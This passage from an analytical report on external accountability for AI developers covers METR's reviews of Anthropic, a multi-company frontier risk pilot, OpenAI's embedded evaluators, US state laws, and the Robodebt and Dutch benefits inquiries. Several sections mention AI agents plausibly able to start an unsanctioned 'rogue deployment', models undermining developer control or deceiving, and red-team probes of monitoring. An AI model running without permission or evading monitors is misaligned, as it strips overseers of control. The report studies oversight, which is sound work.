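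The May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who estimated whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several problems with this survey.

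The lowest answer available was a probability below 50%, so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was no chance. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Because the company contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct this.

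METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate research in an important field.

Public use of a model gives reviewers useful evidence because it does not depend on the company's word. But this evidence is available only after release, so a reviewer assessing a model used only internally would have to rely much more on the company's own records.

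Anthropic could veto the May review, but according to METR, the company did not do so and redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Even an unused veto can matter, because reviewers may soften a criticism to avoid provoking one. This review is fairly blunt and shows no sign of that.

### More access, more redactions

In 2026 METR got much deeper access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

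METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to tell readers that redactions had taken place and whether they affected its findings, and to state its overall conclusions about risk freely. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several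 plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

METR published a companion review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly exceed that figure overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

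Anthropic used a doubling as a warning threshold, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered even though it is trivial as a measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether they had is close to a compliance question, because it concerns whether Anthropic had applied its own rule correctly.

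On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that the review may have contributed, but does not prove that it did.

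METR has accepted in each of these reviews that the risk was low. Its agreement is more reassuring because it did not accept all of Anthropic's arguments. It rejected the survey as inadequate and disputed the August wording. The change in access and redactions is more troubling. In 2025 the public could read most of the relatively little that METR saw. METR saw far more in 2026, but the public could read less than half of the evidence that mattered most.

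METR has also tested safeguards directly. It lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such tests provide evidence about how a control operates, which a critique of a written risk report often cannot.

### Four companies in one assessment

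Most evaluations begin when a company is about to release a model. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months and may have given it access to the company's code and computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, therefore assessed companies during a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they were releasing anything. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

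Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential details could become public, and then wrote a joint public report.

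METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months, so its finding about February and March is a poor guide to the agents these companies use in December. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

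The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response to their comments. METR had more independence than under its earlier agreements, but it says that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and then left.

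Silent withdrawal could badly distort the results of a larger exercise. If ten companies joined and three withdrew after learning from their private reports that their monitoring was poor, the public report might be accurate about the remaining seven and still give a misleading picture of the industry.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relationships affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR might have been less cautious about flattering claims, although leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution. In Bovens's terms, METR could question and judge the companies, but it could not make them keep participating, and the only consequence it could impose was publicity.

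### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Reuters relied on two people familiar with the negotiations, who did not want to be named.

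*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

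Anthropic's distinction could matter in practice. In September, the company named Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it is paying Faculty. A new evaluator that depends on the company for its fee and needs its approval to publish is in a weaker position than METR, which took no payment and, according to its own list of announcements, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

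The companies' main argument for control is that evaluators who work inside them could carry trade secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

This is a reasonable concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But a company can take many of the precautions that Homewood and colleagues suggest without controlling the reviewers' conclusions. For example, it can vet reviewers, record which files they open and keep documents in a secure room.

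The harder cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. A source told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. METR's autumn assessment is an example, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would help the public judge the risk but might also help a competitor copy the methods. METR told readers that evidence was missing, which at least keeps them from mistaking a partial account for a complete one. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the evidence without passing it on.

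Control over when findings are published is easier to justify, because publishing a security flaw immediately could help attackers exploit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. But without a fixed limit on that time, a company could keep an embarrassing finding quiet by delaying the repair.

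### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements, announced on 16 November 2026, with four organisations whose staff will assess OpenAI's work from inside the company. The organisations have different tasks and terms.

| Organisation | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
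| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models to help monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI |

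Goodfire's role is the least like an accountability review because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the role to contract work. The other three are due to give the public some account of their findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about the conditions of the review. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact confidential information.

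Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because outsiders cannot test an internal model themselves. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. The public will know less than the committee and will have to trust it to act on what it learns.

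Apollo Research can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. The terms for conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo's explanation, quoted by Mowshowitz, is that it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

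Critics object mainly that this is much less than OpenAI promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

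The rules on contact with employees could also discourage people from reporting problems. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the employee could not raise a concern this way without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

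EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Nightingale's researchers, the restrictions on access could also keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. A narrow assessment can still be useful if it answers a precise question, such as whether OpenAI's monitors detected misbehaviour in one training run. It becomes misleading if OpenAI or its customers treat it as an assessment of the whole company.

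Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise. A fair judgement has to wait for the reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential, and how fully Apollo can use that right will be a good early test of the programme.

### What laws and pledges add

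All these reviews depend on the companies' consent, but several US states now impose duties that companies cannot decline. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law. Six companies have also made a voluntary pledge in an accord with the White House.

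| Rule | When it applies | What a forum could learn | What a forum could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The company's safety framework; safety incidents, within 15 days; concerns from protected whistleblowers | Compare the company's conduct with its published promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The safety frameworks of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; critical incidents, within 72 hours | Impose a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
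| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Whether an independent auditor has examined a large developer each year, and any findings that reach the forum | Follow up unresolved problems from one audit to the next |
| White House accord | Six companies to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 | Whether each company has hired one | Criticise a company that has not |

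The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure. Regulators and journalists can hold a company to its published framework, but a company could write a weak framework and follow it faithfully. Deadlines for reporting incidents also have no effect on problems a company has not noticed, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which went undetected for eleven months. Whistleblower protection may help more in such cases, but only if at least one employee knows about the problem.

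The New York fine is small for the companies it covers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation would be 0.2% of that revenue, and the share would be much smaller for the largest companies. Bad publicity or a delayed release might cost them more.

The Illinois audits could change the relationship between companies and reviewers, because a developer that dislikes one year's findings will still need an audit the next year. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework could approve a company whose framework is inadequate, and one who sees only documents could miss a safeguard that staff had switched off. Auditors may also be lenient to avoid losing clients if developers choose and pay them.

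The power to request a review also achieves little if nobody uses it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when the report came out. METR later reviewed parts of the report under its own agreement with Anthropic.

The White House accord is the least demanding. It sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit, so a company could keep its pledge by signing a contract on 31 December and have no findings a year later. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. These could be called audits in a broad sense of the word, but none of the four organisations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its whole safety framework.

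## Official inquiries after automated systems failed

An official inquiry with legal powers can order people to testify and organisations to hand over internal messages, whereas a company can refuse an outside reviewer's request for records. Inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands used such powers to find out how automated benefit checks had harmed so many people, and why officials took years to stop.

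### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme commonly called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the report's overview.

The department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the totals their employers had given the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period and calculated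 a debt from the result.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of work, the system spreads her earnings evenly, at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. It then counts A$13,000 as unreported income from her time on benefits, although she owes nothing.

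The department could add a 10% penalty. It deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses that might be years out of date. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

Robodebt used division rather than machine learning, but it is relevant to evaluating AI because most of what went wrong was outside the calculation. Officials treated an unreliable estimate as proof, removed the staff who used to check it, and left recipients to disprove it. They could have done the same with a learned model's output, and the error would have been even harder for recipients to prove.

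### Five years of warnings

Officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. The table lists the main warnings that followed and who could have acted on them.

| Date | Warning | Who could have acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | Both departments | They continued to develop the scheme |
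| February 2015 | Officials tell ministers that the law would need to change | Ministers and Cabinet | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, which said no new law was necessary |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people make contact | Department of Human Services | It launched the full online system in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service and the media describe wrong debts | The responsible ministers | They defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
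| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks about legality | The Ombudsman | He left the legal doubts out of his report |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Both departments | Officials corrected individual cases but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors say in draft advice that the law does not permit averaging | Department of Social Services | It never had the advice finalised |
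| March 2019 | Government lawyers say the department has no legal basis for a debt now before the Federal Court | Department of Human Services | It recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government | It stopped relying solely on averaging in November |

The tribunal could give a claimant redress, but its first-level decisions were not published, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them. The department could have appealed decisions it thought were wrong. Instead, it complied with each decision but ignored the tribunal's reasoning when handling other people's debts.

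The Ombudsman's investigation helped Robodebt survive. Officials first sent him new legal advice that supported averaging, but left out the 2014 advice against it. When he pressed them, they sent the older advice and falsely claimed that the process had since changed to address the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 he reported that the system produced accurate debts "based on the available information". Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

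### What a test of the averaging rule would have shown

An evaluator could easily have exposed the basic error by taking a sample of recipients with complete payslips, calculating what they owed for each fortnight, and comparing the results with the system's. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017.

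But the test would have needed the right standard. The Ombudsman examined the system's business rules and concluded that they reflected the law. Engineers who checked only whether the software followed those rules could also have passed the software, because it would have divided the income correctly.

A test of the calculation would not have revealed the low response rate, though a trial of the whole procedure did. Only evidence about the organisation would have revealed the legal advice, the omission from the Cabinet proposal and the decision to ignore the tribunal. That evidence matters most here because officials already knew about the problem. They would have learned little from a test, but it could have given the Ombudsman a reason to distrust their explanation.

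### Refunds and findings

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million for about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and the cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion. In the original budget package, the government had promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years.

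The government settled a class action in November 2020. According to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*, the government agreed to repay A$751 million, slightly more than the Commission's figure, and to pay A$112 million in interest. An appeal followed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had reported.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Several of its 57 recommendations directly address the ignored warnings. It recommended that departments document any decision not to finalise draft legal advice, that the tribunal publish significant decisions, and that public servants have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

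The Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026, 11 years after Cabinet's budget committee approved the scheme. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised officials to develop the scheme.

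### The Dutch model and the rules around it

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare allowance to about 583,000 households, often before checking their claims. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to decide which applications staff should examine. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The later audit of nine Dutch algorithms did not include this model.

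The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1 based on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month, caseworkers checked the 100 highest-scoring applications and could delay payment or ask for evidence. They could not see why the model had selected an application.

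One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the Netherlands could receive the allowance, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It was more likely to select non-Dutch applicants when other risk indicators were also present. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this discriminatory, as was staff's use of nationality when investigating organised fraud. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these two violations and for keeping unneeded records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities. The minister accepted the findings.

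The worst financial harm came from the repayments demanded after a check. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" rule under which the tax authority could demand back a whole year's allowance if parents had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution. A family that had received €10,000 and left €100 of its own contribution unpaid could owe the full €10,000. Families on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest debts.

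Officials could also label parents as malicious or grossly negligent. These parents could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford and had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments. If they failed to do so, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. It labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a random check, 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons properly or to tell the parents, so some of these parents may have made mistakes.

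Many parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement. A special team investigated childcare organisations, and the tax authority then stopped the allowance for whole groups of their customers before examining individual families. In one case, known as CAF 11, it did this even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation.

No inquiry has shown how much harm the model caused. The regulator examined only the use of nationality, while the parliamentary committee's terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality. Attributing the whole scandal to an algorithm would therefore be wrong.

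### Who could have stopped the Dutch recoveries

| Date | Warning | Who could have acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The Council of State recommends an exception for extreme cases | Cabinet and parliament | They passed the law without one |
| 2009 | The government's lawyer suggests judging each case individually, though he calls full recovery arguable | Tax authority | It chose full recovery, and the highest administrative court upheld this until October 2019 |
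| Late 2014 | Tax officials warn that full recovery causes serious financial problems | Finance and social affairs ministries | Neither ministry drew up a concrete proposal for change |
| March 2017 | An internal adviser recommends compensating the CAF 11 parents | Managers at the tax authority | They rejected the advice, and nobody told the responsible state secretary |
| April 2017 | The regulator receives a complaint about nationality data | Data protection authority | The tax authority gave it wrong information, and it inspected the systems two years later |
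| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman recommends compensation | State secretary for finance | Officials treated CAF 11 as an isolated case |
| June 2019 | The state secretary learns that officials had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters | The cabinet | It waited for an advisory committee, which reported in November |

An auditor with access to the model would have found the nationality indicator on the scorecard, which listed the model's indicators and their weights. A test could also have measured how much the indicator raised an applicant's chance of selection. But a more accurate model that did not use nationality would still have sent families into a process where one missing signature could cost them a year's allowance.

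Only evidence about the organisation could reveal the recovery rule, the labels and the pressure on staff. For example, the tax authority received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. Managers ran the benefits department on this basis until 2019, which gave them a financial reason not to search thoroughly for wrongly rejected claims.

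Asking the tax authority would not have been enough either. Nextens reports that a childminding agency discovered in 2016 that officials were recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. The tax authority nevertheless told the regulator in July 2017 that it had no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Its director of benefits admitted in April 2019 that these answers were incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's chair says in Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* that the tax authority misled the regulator several times.

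The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and families were due at least €30,000 each (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024 (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024). A newspaper investigation found that the finance ministry had also paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims (cited in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

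### What disasters can and cannot teach

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiry reports alone are not enough to establish which warning signs predict them. Suppose ten of 100 automated benefit schemes end in scandal, and inquiries find that officials ignored legal advice in nine of the ten (90%). Ignored advice would be a useful warning sign if officials also ignored it in 27 of the other 90 schemes (30%), but worthless if they ignored it in 81 (90%). Governments don't hold inquiries into the schemes that avoided scandal, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

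Investigators also judge decisions with hindsight. The Dutch committee lists ten moments at which ministers or senior officials could have decided differently, but at the time many of the warnings reached ministers as problems with individual cases. The committee acknowledges this, though it faults ministers for not asking more questions. Hindsight is a weaker objection for Robodebt, because lawyers had identified the central problem in writing before the scheme began.

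Inquiries also come too late for most of the people affected. Australia set up its Royal Commission in August 2022, almost three years after the government stopped relying solely on averaging. The Dutch parliament needed a second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (House of Representatives, 2024), because the first had established what happened but not how it could have happened.

Even so, an inquiry can obtain evidence that voluntary reviews and surveys cannot. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 orders for documents, received more than 958,000 documents, and heard 115 witnesses. It could establish what officials knew when they reassured the Ombudsman and trace decisions to senior officials and ministers, instead of leaving the blame with the staff who operated the system. In the Netherlands, the government sent parliament the full 2017 memo on compensation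 only after a committee member had read out its legal advice at a public hearing.

Inquiries that can compel evidence may still get an incomplete record. The Dutch committee complained that ministries supplied information slowly and sometimes incompletely, and one former state secretary could not remember whether anyone had told him that innocent parents were losing their allowance. Compelling people to speak can also make it harder to punish them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of the two officials for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions they had made during its investigation.

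## How to design an evaluation of accountability

An inquiry reconstructs what went wrong after a system has harmed people. An evaluator who starts earlier can look for the same failures while the system is in use and decide in advance what evidence to collect. The table lists the steps for evaluating the city's fraud checks, each with its nearest counterpart in model testing.

| Step | The city's fraud checks | A model test |
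|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the unit | The ranking as this agency uses it, with its owner and suppliers | One version of a model |
| 2. Name actors and forums | Who must explain what to whom, and what the forum can do | Often only the engineers who want the result |
| 3. Choose a period | January to June | The day of the test |
| 4. List the safeguards claimed | Review before a hold, monthly meetings, appeals | A list of tasks and pass marks |
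| 5. Test design, then operation, then effect | Procedures, then logs and live tests, then wrongful holds | Run the inputs and score the responses |
| 6. Trace complaints | Follow a sample from receipt to redress | Examine the wrong answers |
| 7. Report | To people who can change staffing, contracts or software | To the developer or the public |
| 8. Return | Draw new samples after the promised changes | Rerun the test on the next version |

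### Choosing what to examine

The evaluation covers one deployment, including the agency that owns it and every supplier it relies on, whereas a model test can be limited to the software company's product. The supplier of the wage records is included because a broken data feed could otherwise be mistaken for careless work by caseworkers. If the agency also uses the ranking for housing benefit, with different staff, that is a separate deployment and needs its own evaluation.

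The evaluator then writes down who must explain what to whom. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a chart that helps identify who must explain what. The chart shows how much responsibility each of six roles, from senior leaders to affected communities, has at each stage of a system's life. For the fraud checks, the evaluator would add the forum and its powers. If the contract lets the agency ask why scores changed but does not oblige the software company to answer, the evaluator has found a gap before reviewing any case files.

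Kim and colleagues tried their method on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency. They found that several people had held more than one role and that three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. An evaluator should therefore ask for everyone who held a role during the period, including people who have left.

An evaluation of accountability should cover a period long enough to include a busy season, a software update and some staff turnover. A test on one day can describe a model fairly well, because the model stays the same until somebody changes it, but the office using it can change every week. Live tests can't cover past months, so the evaluator might examine the agency's records for January to June and run live tests from July to September.

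Next, the evaluator lists the safeguards that the agency and its suppliers claim to have. The obvious sources are the contract, the written procedures and the director's statements to the council. Some AI developers also publish such claims. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated research environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, sets out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. An evaluator can test the specific claims in documents like these, but the developer chooses which claims to make.

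Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, start from the concerns of people who run, use or are affected by a system. They turn each concern into a named thing to measure before anyone chooses a method. In their example, a rail operator wants to use AI to screen job applicants. One concern they list under accountability is that the tool might shift liability to frontline workers. One of the open questions is whether anyone records overrides.

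A claimant at the benefits agency might complain that nobody reads her letters. The evaluator could measure this as the number of days between when a complaint arrives and when someone who can release the payment replies. The agency's own list of safeguards may not cover this.

The rail operator is hypothetical, so Holmes and colleagues have not shown that real managers, staff and applicants would agree on what to measure. Their method also needs policies, process maps and incident logs, which they acknowledge are often incomplete or out of date. An evaluator who finds no log of overrides should report that it is missing.

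Finally, each claim should be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. "Staff review claims carefully" is hard to disprove, so a better claim would be "A caseworker opens the wage records before the agency withholds any payment." The evaluator should also set the pass mark before seeing the results, since almost any figure can look acceptable afterwards.

### Testing the design

The design test comes first because it takes little effort and because there is little point in checking whether staff followed a procedure that could not have worked. The evaluator reads the procedure, watches a caseworker handle a claim, and works out what conditions the caseworker would need to catch an error.

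Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting oversight. The user describes the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, then records how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The template covers oversight of single outputs, of patterns over time and of compliance with rules. Someone filling it in for the fraud checks might find that caseworkers can override a single score but nobody is responsible for spotting similar mistakes across many cases.

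Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it usefully exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. However, the researchers filled in the template themselves and did not measure whether oversight improved afterwards.

The design test should also check whether caseworkers would have enough time to follow the procedure. If the procedure allows 15 minutes per claim and the agency expects each caseworker to receive 40 claims a day, the work would take ten hours a day. An evaluator can tell from these figures that the safeguard's design is unworkable, without examining the logs.

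### How much a clean sample shows

To test whether a safeguard works in practice, the evaluator can draw case files at random and check whether staff followed the procedure. Even if the files for 60 flagged claims all show that a caseworker opened the wage records before the agency withheld money, the safeguard could still fail in other cases.

Surgeons have the same difficulty when they have not yet seen a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends a simple rule. If none of *n* patients has had the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30.

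The rule follows from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. If a share *p* of all files contain a failure, the chance that *n* random files are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 60 clean files, the exact limit is 4.9%, so nearly 50 of the agency's 1,000 flagged claims could have gone without a proper check. Reducing the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean files. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to just under 8%.

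The rule assumes that the inspector recognises every failure. An inspector who would notice only half of them can claim a limit of about 10% after 60 clean files, not 5%. The rule also assumes random selection, so it does not apply if a manager picked the files.

A sample drawn from the review log may miss payments that the agency withheld without any review, whereas a list from the payment system would include them. Staff can also tidy records before an inspector arrives, as one of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents described. An evaluator can make this harder by choosing the files without notice and comparing some of them with the software company's own copies.

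*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper limits compounds their pessimism, and that using the rule to compare options can produce incoherent results. Suppose one office has no failures in 30 files and another has two in 40. The first office's upper limit is about 10% and the second's observed rate is 5%, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first office is worse. The evaluator should use the same measure for both offices, either the estimated rate or the upper limit.

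When a procedure has several steps, following whole cases through it gives a more precise limit on the failure rate than checking each step separately. If an evaluator checks 60 files at each of three steps and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5% for each step, and adding the three limits gives about 15%. But if these are the same 60 files, all of them passed the whole procedure, so the upper limit for a failure at any step is still about 5%.

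### Planting cases with known errors

A file can show that a caseworker opened the wage records, but not whether the caseworker would have noticed a mistake. To test that, evaluators can add seeded cases to the office's normal work. These cases have a known right answer, which is the main advantage of a model test.

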